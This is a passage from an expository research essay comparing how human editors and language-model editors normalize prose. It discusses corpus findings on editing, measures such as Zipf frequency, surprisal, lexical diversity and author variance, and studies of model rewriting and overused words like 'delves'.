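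The editors had a clearer effect on lexical diversity and sentence length. Bisiada measured diversity as the number of different words in a 500-word stretch divided by 500, averaged over all such stretches in the text. It rose from 0.81 to 0.82, or roughly five more different words in every 500. This rise and the shortening of sentences were both statistically significant, and they brought the translations closer to the articles written in German. He concludes that editing largely simplifies texts. The shorter sentences fit that conclusion, but a more varied vocabulary is the opposite of simplification as Baker and Laviosa described it.

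The magazine's house style explains much of what the editors did. Serbina and colleagues report that it instructs translators to avoid jargon, impersonal language, the passive voice and noun-heavy prose, and to break up nested sentences. In the typical manuscript, 11.1% of finite verbs were passive, compared with 6.7% in the typical published version. Yet when the researchers combined 36 features, the manuscripts and published versions had similar profiles, with only a slight tendency for the published versions to be closer to texts originally written in German. Most of the features were grammatical, so this analysis would not detect an editor replacing one verb with another.

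*Translation and editing* (Bisiada, 2017) examined how magazine editors handled nouns made from verbs in German translations of English articles. In 541 places, the translator had replaced an English verb with a noun, as in "the increase of a brand's value" for "increasing brand equity". The editors restored a verb in 202 of them (37%) and kept the noun in the rest. They were more likely to restore the verb when another phrase depended on the noun and made the sentence dense. German professional writing is known for favoring nouns, so these edits moved the text away from a general convention and toward the magazine's own.

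In an example from the same article, an editor made a translation more colorful. The English described leaders who enjoyed "soundly thrashing their competitors". The translator used an abstract noun for outdoing them, and the editor changed this to a phrase about showing competitors the taillights. By contrast, Bisiada cites a study by Sinner of 26 romance novels translated from English into German, in which editors removed swear words and sexual references that the translators had already toned down. This is the sanitizing that Kenny suspected.

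### Drafts from the European Commission

Ulrych and Murphy based their case mainly on EuroCom, a corpus of 156 documents from 2005 to 2008, written in English at the European Commission, mostly by non-native speakers. Native speakers in the Commission's editing unit then revised the documents. The original and revised versions each total about a million words.

Ulrych and Murphy found that "in order to" and "as well as" were more common in EuroCom than in the British National Corpus, which they treated as unmediated English. They inferred that the two phrases are rare in unmediated English. Bisiada objects that the British National Corpus consists mostly of published newspapers, journals and books, so editors had worked on most of it too.

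The drafts are also evidence against attributing these phrases to editing. Murphy's *Mediated Language in Non-native Speaker Texts from the European Commission* reports that the editors sometimes added the phrases but more often removed them, reducing "in order to" from 183 uses to 139 and "as well as" from 125 to 99.

EuroCom is more informative about what editors change. In a sample of 15 documents, Murphy classified 69% of the revisions as objective, meaning they concerned grammar, spelling, punctuation or house rules such as writing "the US" instead of "the USA". The other 31% were improvements in wording or content. She considered these rather personal and expected them to vary between editors, though she did not compare individual editors.

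Some of the improvements are normalization in the strict sense. Anselmi found editors replacing correct wording with more usual wording. One changed "stimulated the development" to "encouraged further development". In a reference corpus of about 553 million words of English, "development" was the object of "encourage" 298 times and of "stimulate" 126 times. Another editor replaced "expediting" with "speed up". The edited versions contained 101 more uses of "help" than the drafts and 47 more of "need", in place of alternatives such as "facilitate" and "contribute to". These increases are stronger evidence than the individual examples because they are net of any edits in the opposite direction, such as replacing "help" with "facilitate".

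These editors moved formal documents toward plain English, whereas the editors in Kruger's later study made popular writing more formal. The Commission's staff had a booklet, *How to write clearly*, with instructions to keep writing short and simple. The editors may have chosen "help" because it is the familiar word or because their employer recommended such words, and the corpus cannot show which.

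The editors also left a good deal of unconventional English alone. Phrases such as "as regards" and "with regard to" opened sentences 242 times per million words in the drafts and 237 times in the edited versions. "As regards" alone became slightly more common, opening sentences 118 times per million words after editing, compared with 0.4 times in the reference corpus. Anselmi attributes this to interference, in which the texts in front of the editors influenced them. An author might call this restraint, although the surviving phrases were probably habits that few of the authors had chosen deliberately.

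### A baseline for model editors

Human editors do normalize, so it isn't unusual for a model to sometimes replace "stimulate" with "encourage". But most of the editors' changes are local. At the Commission, more than two thirds were corrections or matters of house style, and the German editors kept most of the nouns that they could have turned into verbs. Abdulhai and colleagues found that even students revising their own essays, who were free to change anything, replaced fewer words than a model did.

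The direction of a human editor's changes depends largely on the publication. An author who writes for a magazine can read its style guide, argue with its editor or publish elsewhere. Someone who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot usually supplies no style guide, so the model edits toward its default style, whether the paragraph comes from a business report or a ghost story.

The German editors made vocabulary more varied, as van Nuenen's models did. The editors' increase was small and the models' was large, but van Nuenen used a different measure, so the sizes are not directly comparable. Word length, which is easier to compare, stayed practically unchanged under the German editors and rose under the models. Differences in language and genre could account for part of that gap.

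The human studies provide the least evidence about predictability, the sense of "mainstream" that matters most for model editors. The researchers counted words and constructions but did not measure surprisal. Their closest measure was the frequency of common three-word sequences, which fell in Kruger's edited texts and hardly changed in Bisiada's. This gives little reason to think human editing makes prose more predictable, but a text can lose stock phrases and still become easier to predict word by word. A direct test would compare human and model edits of the same drafts, made under the same instructions and scored the same way.

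## How can normalization be measured in an edited text?

Comparing model editors with human editors requires scores that can be computed for any draft and its edited version, whoever edited it. Most of these scores come from the hypotheses in translation research, because each hypothesis predicts a particular difference between the two texts.

| Hypothesis | What an edit should do if it is true | What would count against it |
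|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Raise the average frequency of the words and lower lexical diversity | Rarer words or a more varied vocabulary |
| Normalization | Lower surprisal, and replace marked words with conventional ones more often than the reverse | Equal numbers of changes in both directions, or a fall in surprisal that comes only from corrected errors |
| Leveling out | Reduce the variance between authors | Authors who differ as much as before, even if all of them have moved |
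| Explicitation | Add connectives such as "because" and full forms such as "do not" | No more connectives or full forms than in the draft |

### Word frequency

A raw count of a word's occurrences depends on the size of the corpus. In *SUBTLEX-UK*, Van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014) proposed the Zipf scale as a standard unit of word frequency. A word's Zipf value is the base-10 logarithm of its frequency per billion words. A word that occurs once per million words scores 3, and each additional point means the word is ten times as common.

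Their own list comes from about 201 million words of BBC television subtitles. On that list "insatiable" and "dumpling" score about 3, "muffin" 4, "bedroom" 5, "great" 6, and "the" and "on" 7. Some words never occur in the corpus, and zero has no logarithm, so the formula adds one to every count:

Zipf value = log₁₀ [(count + 1) / (201.336 + 0.159)] + 3

Here 201.336 is the size of the corpus in millions of words, and 0.159 is the number of different words, also in millions. The second figure adjusts for words missing from the corpus. A missing word scores 0.696, and a word that occurs ten times scores 1.737.

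A researcher scores a passage by averaging the values of its words. In "The kettle sulked on the hob", "the" and "on" have values of about 7 in the list. The example below uses hypothetical counts for the other words: 1,999 for "kettle", 19 for "sulked", 39 for "simmered", 799 for "hob" and 399 for "stove".

| Version | The | kettle | verb | on | the | noun | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
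| Draft | 7 | 4.0 | 2.0 (sulked) | 7 | 7 | 3.6 (hob) | 5.1 |
| Edit | 7 | 4.0 | 2.3 (simmered) | 7 | 7 | 3.3 (stove) | 5.1 |

The editor has replaced both words the author might care about, but the mean has not changed because the more common verb offsets the rarer noun.

Averages over longer texts are even less sensitive. Changing "insatiable" to "great" is a jump of three points, from one word in a million to one in a thousand, but it raises the mean of a 244-word story, the average length in van Nuenen's sample, by only 0.012. An editor can move the mean much further by adding or removing words like "the" and "that", which doesn't show whether it prefers plain vocabulary. It is therefore better to exclude function words and report separately how the frequency of the replaced words changed.

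### Surprisal and perplexity

To measure predictability, a researcher runs a language model over the text and records the probability it gives to each word.

surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

mean surprisal = total surprisal / number of words

perplexity = 2^(mean surprisal)

Perplexity is the same information on another scale. A text with a perplexity of 32 is as hard to predict, on average, as a series of choices among 32 equally likely words.

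Suppose the scoring model gives "sulked" a probability of 1 in 4,096 after "The kettle", and gives "simmered" 1 in 64. Their surprisals are 12 bits and 6 bits. If the six-word draft sentence totals 36 bits, its mean surprisal is 6 bits per word and its perplexity is 64. Replacing only "sulked" with "simmered" lowers the total to 30 bits, the mean to 5 and the perplexity to 32, as long as the later words stay equally predictable.

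Replacing the verb also changes how predictable the later words are, because the model estimates the probability of "on the hob" partly from the verb. To measure the effect of a single replacement, a researcher can make only that change to the original sentence.

Mean surprisal can also fall when the editor keeps all of the author's words. Suppose the five words of "She said she would come" total 40 bits, a mean of 8. If an editor inserts the optional "that", which adds 2 bits, the mean falls to 7. This kind of insertion is called explicitation, and a researcher who looked only at the mean would record it as normalization. Words late in a long text also tend to be easier to predict because the model has more context, so an editor that expands a story may lower its mean surprisal just by making it longer. Reporting surprisal at the replaced words, as well as over the whole text, removes most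 of this ambiguity.

### Vocabulary and explicitness

The simplest measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number. "The kettle sulked on the hob" has five different words out of six, a ratio of 0.83. The ratio falls as a text grows, because words like "the" repeat, so an editor that cuts a story by a third will raise the ratio even if it adds no new words.

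The moving-average type-token ratio, which Bisiada used on German business articles, avoids this by averaging the ratio over every stretch, or window, of a fixed length:

moving average = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₖ) / (k × W)

W is the number of words in the window, k is the number of positions the window can take, and each V is the number of different words in the window at one position. Bisiada's window of 500 words would not fit into a 244-word story, and results from windows of different sizes are not comparable.

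MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity that van Nuenen used, instead gauges how long a text runs before it becomes repetitive. The program reads from the beginning and updates the type-token ratio after each word. When the ratio falls to 0.72, it marks the end of a stretch and starts again from the next word.

MTLD = number of words / number of stretches

A 240-word story that contains three stretches has an MTLD of 80. An unfinished stretch at the end counts as a fraction. If its ratio has fallen only to 0.86, halfway from 1 to 0.72, it counts as half a stretch. The program then repeats the procedure backward from the end of the text and averages the two results. MTLD depends less on length than the plain ratio does, but in a short story it is calculated from only two or three stretches, so changing a few words can shift it considerably.

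None of these measures can distinguish inventive word choice from variation used only to avoid repetition. If an author writes that the kettle sulked, the boiler sulked and the cat sulked, an editor may change the last two verbs to "brooded" and "moped". The change raises measured diversity but ruins the joke, which depended on the repetition. Misspellings also raise diversity, since a program counts "recieve" and "receive" as different words.

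Researchers usually measure explicitation by counting connectives and full forms per thousand words. A better method is to count how often a writer chose the explicit form when both forms were possible. Bisiada did this for *dass*, the German "that", by selecting verbs and nouns that can take either a *dass* clause or an alternative and counting both.

| Instances per 10,000 words | Translations before editing | The same translations after editing | Articles written in German |
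|---|---|---|---|
| With *dass* | 17.48 | 17.41 | 9.29 |
| With an alternative | 8.52 | 9.47 | 7.48 |
| Share with *dass* | 67% | 65% | 55% |

The translations used *dass* almost twice as often as the German articles, but they also contained more places where it was optional. In those places, the translations used it 67% of the time, compared with 55% for the articles. The editors hardly changed either figure.

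### Differences between authors

Leveling out is a fall in the spread between authors, which researchers usually measure by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

variance = [(x₁ − mean)² + … + (xₙ − mean)²] / n

Suppose that five authors use 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 contractions per thousand words, and that two editors revise all five.

| | Contractions per thousand words | Mean | Variance |
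|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 200 |
| Editor A | 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 | 25 | 200 |
| Editor B | 21, 23, 25, 27, 29 | 25 | 8 |

Editor B has removed most of the differences between the authors, partly by adding contractions to the two most formal texts, but the two editors would look identical in a study that reported only averages.

Levene's test checks whether a difference in spread could be due to chance. It replaces each value with its distance from its group's mean and compares the average distances. For the drafts, the distances are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20, which average 12. The distances are the same for Editor A but average 2.4 for Editor B. Comparing Editor B's versions with the drafts gives a test statistic of 6.3. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a value above 5.3 about one time in twenty, so five authors would be just enough to detect leveling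 this extreme.

The test treats the drafts and the edits as unrelated groups, but Van Nuenen applied it to 58 features of the same stories before and after rewriting. Paired tests would make better use of such data, as would repeatedly resampling authors, with each author's drafts and edits kept together.

Variance also shrinks when an editor reduces every author's rate by the same proportion. If an editor removes half of each author's contractions, the rates become 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. The variance falls from 200 to 50, but the last author still uses five times as many contractions as the first. Whether this counts as leveling out depends on whether readers notice absolute or relative differences, so researchers should report both. Relative spread can be measured by dividing the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by the mean, which gives the same result before and after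 editing in this example.

The same distinction affects the size of a reported shift. Researchers often express a change as Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation, but they can choose which standard deviation to use. Editor A's shift of five contractions is about 0.35 of the standard deviation between the drafts. It can't be divided by the standard deviation of the changes themselves, which is zero because every author lost exactly five. Van Nuenen used the standard deviation between texts for ten of his 13 features, and the standard deviation of the changes for contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words. His averages over all 13 mix these two units, so "1.11 standard deviations" has no single exact meaning. The averages are still useful for comparing one prompt or model with another.

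Jensen-Shannon divergence compares whole distributions of words instead of one feature at a time. For two texts with word proportions P and Q, the researcher first calculates their average, M, and then measures how far each text is from it:

M = (P + Q) / 2

divergence = ½ Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w) / M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w) / M(w)]

The sums run over every word w. The result is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for texts with no words in common. Suppose one writer describes eyes closing with "shut" 80% of the time and "close" the rest, while another does the opposite. The divergence between them on this choice is 0.28. If an editor changes their use of "shut" to 60% and 40% respectively, the divergence drops to 0.03.

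Divergence measured over a full vocabulary mostly reflects subject matter. A cookery column and a match report will diverge even if their authors have similar writing habits, so a study of style should measure only function words or choices between synonyms. Short texts also diverge by chance. The divergence between two texts by the same author is a useful baseline. If edited texts by different authors diverge no more than that, editing has erased the authors' differences on this measure.

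A more intuitive test is to match each edited text to its source. Van Nuenen described each text by mean word length and by statistics on the variety of two-, three- and four-character sequences. He then checked whether the nearest of the 300 originals was its source. Random guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time. He repeated the test with Burrows's Delta, a standard measure in authorship research. It expresses the rate of each of the most frequent words in standard deviations from that word's average, then averages the absolute differences between two texts.

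Matching can fail even when authors have not become more alike. If an editor removes ten contractions per thousand words from each of the five authors above, the rates become 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The author who started at 20 now matches the draft of the author who started at 10, and the three authors with higher rates are mismatched in the same way. Only the first author still matches the right draft, which is no better than guessing, yet the differences between authors have not changed. Adding the average shift back before matching would solve the problem in this example. Van Nuenen also had only one text from each source, so his test concerns whether a story remains identifiable. Testing whether an author remains identifiable would require several texts by each author.

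### The choice of standard

A word list records particular people's usage. Van Heuven and colleagues caution against using American frequencies carelessly in British research, because spellings differ and words such as "biscuits" and "pants" have different meanings. In the kettle example, "stove" was half as common as "hob". If "stove" were ten times as common as "hob" in an American list, the noun's score would rise by 1 point instead of falling by 0.3, and the same edit would count as a shift to more common words.

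Register matters at least as much. *Alphabetical frequency list*, from UCREL, a corpus research center at Lancaster University, gives separate counts for British speech and writing. Speakers contracted "are" to "'re" in 48% of cases, and writers in only 9%. A personal story that contracts it a quarter of the time is therefore more formal than typical speech but less formal than typical writing. Researchers can reduce this problem by using a list that separates genres, such as the one from WordFrequency.info, which covers eight, including blogs, fiction and academic writing.

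The lists are also limited for rare words, which are the words of most interest. One UCREL list of headwords stops at ten occurrences per million (a Zipf value of 4), so it omits every low-frequency word. In the small part of SUBTLEX-UK that covers programs for preschool children, a word that never occurs gets a Zipf value of 2.231, which is higher than the value of a word that occurs ten times in the full corpus. Scores from different lists should therefore never be averaged together.

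Surprisal uses the scoring model as its standard, and that model may favor the same words as the editor. A chatbot tends to write words to which it gives a high probability, so its edits will almost inevitably look predictable if a researcher scores them with the same model or a closely related one. For example, if the chatbot overuses "tapestry", a scorer trained on similar data will give the word low surprisal even where a human reader would find it jarring.

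GPT-2, which van Nuenen used as the scorer, dates from 2019 and has had no preference optimization, so it is reasonably safe from this objection. But it is a weak model by current standards, and it will tend to assign low probability to slang that came into use after its training. An editor that removed such slang would appear to normalize the text even if readers in 2026 found the slang ordinary. Agreement among several scorers of different ages and origins would be more convincing than a result from any one of them.

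People can also serve as the standard. A researcher can show them "The kettle ___ on the hob" and record how many write each verb. This avoids models, but it is slow and can't rank rare choices. With fifty participants, a word that one person in a hundred would choose and a word that nobody would choose will probably both score zero.

Measuring whether an edit preserves an individual's voice requires a model trained on that person's writing. A researcher could fine-tune a copy of the scoring model on an author's other texts, then use both models to score each text before and after editing. If editing makes the text more predictable to the general model and less predictable to the author's model, the editor has moved the text away from the author's usual writing. This method requires a lot of writing from each author, so it only works for fairly prolific ones.

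### Apparent normalization

The weakness in Kenny's percentages is that almost any change to very unusual wording makes it more ordinary. This is an example of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of anything selected for an extreme value to be less extreme when measured again.

Suppose four interchangeable verbs have Zipf values of 2, 3, 4 and 5 and appear equally often in a set of drafts. An editor with no preferences replaces each verb at random with one of the other three. A verb at 2 becomes one at 3, 4 or 5, for an average gain of two points. A verb at 5 loses two points on average. Across all four verbs, the changes cancel out. A researcher who had selected only the verb at 2 would report a strong pull toward common words.

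We can detect the mistake by counting all the verbs, or by running the test backward: selecting the rarest verbs in the edited texts and looking up the verbs they replaced. With the random editor, those original verbs are on average two points more common than their replacements, so the backward test suggests an equally strong pull toward rare words. An editor that really preferred common words would produce a larger change in the forward test than in the backward one.

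Regression to the mean also affects comparisons between authors. Someone who uses ten contractions per thousand words will usually use two or three in a 244-word story, but may by luck use six. If a researcher picks out the heaviest users from one story each, part of their excess is luck, and any editor that recomposes the text may seem to pull them toward the average. Researchers can avoid this by classifying authors by one text and measuring the effect on another, or by grouping texts by something other than the feature being measured. Van Nuenen grouped stories by source and found that contractions fell in transcripts of speech and rose slightly in written recollections that were already formal. Since he did not choose the groups for their contraction rates, regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation.

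Errors also produce false results, because every measure of unusual wording responds to them. If an author types "simmerred", the word will be missing from a frequency list, a language model will give it a very low probability, and a search for one-off words may return it as a coinage. Correcting it then counts as a loss of originality. The effect would be largest among the least practised writers, whose drafts contain the most errors.

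Some of these corrections are debatable. In one story in van Nuenen's study, GPT-5.4 changed "reoccurring" to "recurring". He treats this as a spelling correction, but many dictionaries accept "reoccurring", and some writers use it for things that happen again but not regularly.

Bisiada points out another flaw in searching for words that occur only once. The search misses any word that an author invents and then reuses, even though a repeated coinage is especially characteristic of its author.

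### A sound design

A good study would start with several texts by each of many authors, all written before chatbots were common, so that no model had already edited them. A human editor would correct the definite errors in some of the texts, and a second person would check the corrections, since Staruch and colleagues found that annotators miss many errors. Any further change to the corrected texts would then be a matter of style.

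Readers would mark the unusual words before anyone had seen an edit, since they might otherwise notice a word only because the model removed it. Where possible, the authors would say which of these words they had chosen on purpose. Kenny's tests of precision and recall remain useful for checking whether software can find such words when there are too many texts for people to read.

Each marked word also needs an ordinary word from the same text for comparison, ideally of the same part of speech. An editor that replaces 40% of the marked words and 35% of the ordinary ones is mainly a heavy rewriter, while one that replaces 40% and 5% is singling out the unusual words. Judges would then see the original and the replacement in random order, without knowing which was which, and decide which was more conventional. This procedure counts changes both toward and away from conventional wording, and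 it doesn't depend on a word list.

The researchers would need to match sentences by hand where the editor had rearranged them. In van Nuenen's study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro merged clauses and left stories with four or five fewer sentences on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 split clauses and added nine sentences. A marked word can disappear during such edits because the editor cut the whole statement, which is a loss to the author but different from replacing the word.

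Professional editors would revise the same drafts under the same instructions. Two editors per text would be better than one, because the difference between their edits indicates how much competent editors disagree. If a model's edits fall within that range, it is behaving like another editor on that text, but this doesn't show whether it makes many authors alike.

The instructions should range from correcting errors only to free rewriting. An instruction to return the text unchanged is also useful, because it shows how much the model alters without permission. Each request should run several times. Van Nuenen repeated the rewriting of 50 stories three times, and the median reliability of his measures was 0.83, where 1 would mean that repeated runs ranked and scored the stories identically. He also compared putting the prompt in the standing instructions with putting it in the user's message,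 and the pattern of changes across features was similar, with a median correlation of 0.82.

His study had paired texts, three prompts and these repeated runs, so it can establish that the models changed the stories in a consistent direction. But because it had no human editors, no words marked in advance and no error-free subset, it cannot establish how much of the fall in surprisal came from correcting mistakes, or whether a human editor given the same request would have made similar changes.

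## Do model editors replace rare words with common ones?

On the whole, they do not. Current model editors tend to replace everyday words with longer, less common ones, and the edited versions repeat words less than the drafts did. There are signs that the editors also remove some of the very rarest words. The edited text is usually easier to predict than the original.

### Three hundred rewritten stories

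The most detailed evidence comes from van Nuenen's experiment, which used 300 stories from EmpathicStories, a collection of first-person narratives that researchers assembled to study empathy. The collection includes oral history transcripts, Reddit posts, confessions from an MIT Facebook page, and written recollections from the Hippocorpus dataset. In March 2026, van Nuenen sent every story to all three models with each of the three prompts (improve, rewrite, and improve while preserving the author's voice), which produced 2,700 rewritten stories.

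When prompted to improve the story, all three models moved all 13 features in the same direction. The percentages below are averages across the models.

| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | +52.7% |
| Vocabulary richness, based on words used only once (Honoré's R) | +32.7% |
| Repetition of words (Yule's K) | −19.9% |
| Word length | +8.5% |
| Variety of three-character sequences | +3.2% |
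| Share of function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8.4% |
| Share of text taken up by the 50 most frequent words | −11.5% |
| Contractions | −31.4% |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% |
| Emotion words | +14.4% |
| Sentence length | +7.1% |
| Commas | +66.6% |
| Dashes | +325.7% |

The figure for dashes is so large because the stories' authors used few of them. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Van Nuenen chose the 13 features from earlier research on style, so the agreement between models on these features might not extend to others.

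In one of the oral histories, a health insurer's chief actuary giving career advice said, "I wouldn't just shut yourself off to those opportunities." Gemini, asked only to rewrite the story, produced "I urge you never to close yourself off to the unknown." It dropped the contraction and the jump from "I" to "yourself", which is common in speech. The actuary repeated "opportunities" in the next sentence. Gemini kept the word there but changed the earlier one to "the unknown", which makes the vocabulary more varied and changes the advice. None of the words in the new sentence is rare, yet it sounds less like a particular person talking. Van Nuenen picked his examples from stories with large changes, so many edits are milder than this.

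These results are strong evidence against simplification, but they are mixed on explicitation. The models wrote out contractions in full, but they also cut causal connectives such as "because" and "therefore" by about half a standard deviation. They used more abstract nouns such as "realization" and more phrases of hindsight such as "looking back", but fewer clauses about actions and perceptions. Van Nuenen describes the resulting narrator as one who has already understood the events and no longer argues from cause to effect.

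The models differed a good deal in how much they changed:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change when asked to improve, in standard deviations | 0.60 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| Average change when asked to rewrite | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.57 |
| Average change when asked to preserve the voice | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Perplexity to GPT-2 after improvement (originals: 22.8) | 17.7 | 20.7 | 21.8 |
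| Share of 58 features that varied less between stories | 60% | 78% | 74% |
| Improved stories matched to their originals | 14.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

At these rates, the test would correctly match about 43 stories for GPT-5.4, five for Claude and three for Gemini, compared with one by guessing. A version of the test that used features of the words gave nearly the same rates. A shift shared by all the stories may explain some of this loss, but the stories also became more alike. Claude's edits reduced the variance of the typical feature by 26% and the overall spread of the stories around their average by 9%.

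Asking the model to keep the author's voice reduced the average change by about a third. The increases in word length and emotion words shrank by more than half, but the losses of first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only 10 to 15%, and lexical diversity still rose by 35%. Van Nuenen suggests that such a request limits what a model adds more than what it removes.

Asking Claude to preserve the author's voice also made its versions more uniform. Variance fell in 95% of the features, compared with 78% when the prompt didn't mention voice, and the typical reduction grew from 26% to 34%. The other two models did not show the same increase in uniformity. In one story, the author messages a stranger whose display name has become "disgusting trash", and is happy to have cheered them up. Claude's voice-preserving version added the line "Something inside me shifted" and a closing reflection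 on small acts of kindness, which make the story more emotional, but in a familiar literary way.

### Everyday words and very rare ones

None of van Nuenen's features directly measures how common words are in the language. Longer words tend to be rarer, so word length is a rough guide. Another feature is the share taken up by the 50 most frequent words, which van Nuenen defines once by the most frequent words in each story and once by those in the whole collection. Under the first definition, the share would fall whenever a story repeated its words less, even if those words were no rarer. Under either definition, most of the 50 would be function words, so the share is little help in judging whether an editor prefers "simmered" to "sulked".

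Studies of polished academic and encyclopedic writing provide more direct evidence. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) had ChatGPT-4o polish research abstracts and compared them with the originals. The polished abstracts had higher lexical sophistication, roughly the use of advanced or uncommon words, but simpler sentence structure. The result held for other models and prompts, and for abstracts by both native and non-native English speakers. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025), Wikipedia articles revised by GPT and Gemini models had more long words, fewer one-syllable words and slightly higher lexical diversity. A typical edit replaced "is important" with "demonstrates significance".

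An average can hide what happens to the rarest words, which are the ones that an author is most likely to have invented or searched for. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, examined common and rare vocabulary separately. They had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, paraphrase eight collections of text, from forum answers to scientific papers, with instructions to keep the meaning and the approximate length. They then ranked the words in each version by frequency. According to Zipf's law, a regularity found in natural languages, a word's frequency depends on its rank in roughly this way:

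frequency ∝ 1 / rank^α

A larger α means word frequency drops more steeply from one rank to the next. Huang and colleagues estimated one α for the 2,000 most frequent words and another for the rest.

In ANTIQUE, a collection of forum answers, α for the frequent words fell from 1.06 to 0.95. The 20th most frequent word was about 11.6 times as common as the 200th in the originals but only 8.9 times as common in the paraphrases, so the model used common words more evenly. For the rarer words, α rose from 1.65 to 1.85. Multiplying a word's rank by ten divided its frequency by 44 in the originals and by 71 in the paraphrases, so the rarest words became even rarer. The pattern for frequent words held in seven of the eight collections, and the one for rarer words held in all eight.

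Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with a separate measure, which scored each word by how few of the human-written documents contained it. Compared with the originals, the paraphrases' frequent words appeared in fewer documents and their rare words appeared in more. The vocabulary seems to have moved toward the middle of the frequency range from both ends. The model replaced "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", and it used "additionally" and "furthermore" more often. It used technical terms such as "catalyzes" and emotional words such as "humiliated" less often.

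Spelling correction probably explains part of the loss of rare words, since forum posts contain more misspellings than encyclopedia articles. The α for rare words rose by 0.16 and 0.20 in the two forum collections, but by only 0.04 to 0.06 in the four based on Wikipedia. That smaller rise is harder to explain by spelling correction alone. Huang and colleagues got similar results with two other models and at several temperatures, but all the models were small and well behind those people use now. The current evidence that model editors avoid everyday words is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they avoid very rare ones.

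### The words that models overuse

Language models use certain words unusually often, and researchers have tracked some of them by their sudden spread in published writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They projected each word's 2024 frequency from its frequency in 2021 and 2022, then compared the projection with the actual figure.

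"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in almost 14 times as many and "showcasing" in almost 11 times as many. In all, 379 style words appeared markedly more often than expected, and two thirds of them were verbs. During the COVID pandemic, by contrast, almost all the excess words were subject terms, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir".

Ratios like these pick out words that used to be rare, because a word that was already in half of all abstracts cannot become 28 times as common. Kobak and colleagues therefore also calculated the difference between the actual and expected shares of abstracts containing each word. The words with large differences included ordinary ones. "Potential" appeared in an extra 5.2% of abstracts, "findings" in an extra 4.1% and "crucial" in an extra 3.7%. Models evidently increase the use of both rare and common words.

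These excesses also give a minimum estimate of how many authors used a model. In a follow-up, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) use the word "these" as an example. By December 2025 it appeared in 50% of abstracts, when they would have expected 33%. So among the 67% of abstracts that would normally have lacked the word, about a quarter now had it:

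minimum share of model-assisted abstracts = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

The true share is higher, because a model does not add "these" to everything it edits. Holzwarth and colleagues combined many marker words and searched whole papers, and estimated that 89% of biomedical papers at the end of 2025 showed signs of a model's help. They describe many of the markers, such as "exacerbating" and "invaluable", as uncommon vocabulary.

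Neither study compared drafts with edited versions, so some authors may have written "delves" themselves after seeing it elsewhere. An earlier experiment makes editing a likely cause. *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 10,000 real abstracts from 2022 and compared the frequency of each word before and after. The changes correlated with those in scientists' actual abstracts once ChatGPT was available. However, *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) found that ChatGPT's revisions affected the frequency of only a minority of words.

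Language models also favor particular words outside science and in languages other than English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from before ChatGPT's release. He gave the first half of each sentence to GPT-4.1-mini and compared its continuation with the real second half. In English, a form of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. "Additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's continuations and "revolutionize" in 59, while neither appeared in the human ones. The model always chose its most likely next word, which can inflate the counts for words it favors, but the ranking of overused words hardly changed when Juzek allowed more randomness.

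Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns meaning "importance" in 20, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18. The overused words vary by model. Rankings from GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku had a correlation of 0.85, while the correlation with Gemini was only 0.46.

Juzek also found that in news writing, the 20 most overused words became more common in 26 of the languages between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. They rose by 15.1% on average, while a set of comparison words fell by 4.5%. The overused words became less common in eight languages, including Japanese and Korean, perhaps partly because the mix of news sites in the collection also changed.

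These counts come from models continuing news stories, so they show the models' writing habits rather than how they would edit an author's draft. They also show that words a model uses routinely can be rare in human writing. If an editor with these habits changed "said" to "emphasized", it would replace a common word with a much less common one, and many authors would still find the result bland.

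### How varied vocabulary can be predictable

Van Nuenen's models made the stories both more varied and more predictable, even though rarer words and less repetition should each make a text harder to predict. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test that uses sentences built from words of different frequencies, found that sentences with rarer words had lower probability in every model it examined that had been trained only on prediction. Language models also assign a higher probability to a word that has just appeared, so avoiding repetition should make a text less predictable. Other changes in the edited stories must have more than offset both effects.

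Model editors may remove a few very unexpected words while making many others slightly less expected. Suppose nine words in a ten-word sentence each have a surprisal of 4 bits and the tenth has 14, for an average of 5. An editor replaces the tenth word and makes the rest fancier, so that every word now has a surprisal of 4.8 bits. Nine of the ten words are harder to predict, but the average has fallen. This would fit the movement toward the middle of the frequency range that Huang and colleagues found.

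Uncommon words can also appear in conventional phrases. Gemini's version of the actuary's story mentions "rigorous demands" and a "highly specialized and unique skill set". "Specialized" is not an everyday word, but it is predictable after "highly", as "set" is after "skill". Text full of different clichés can still score very well on lexical diversity.

Model editors make text more predictable in a third way, by repairing misspellings, missing punctuation and sentences that change course halfway through. These errors are common in transcribed speech and forum posts.

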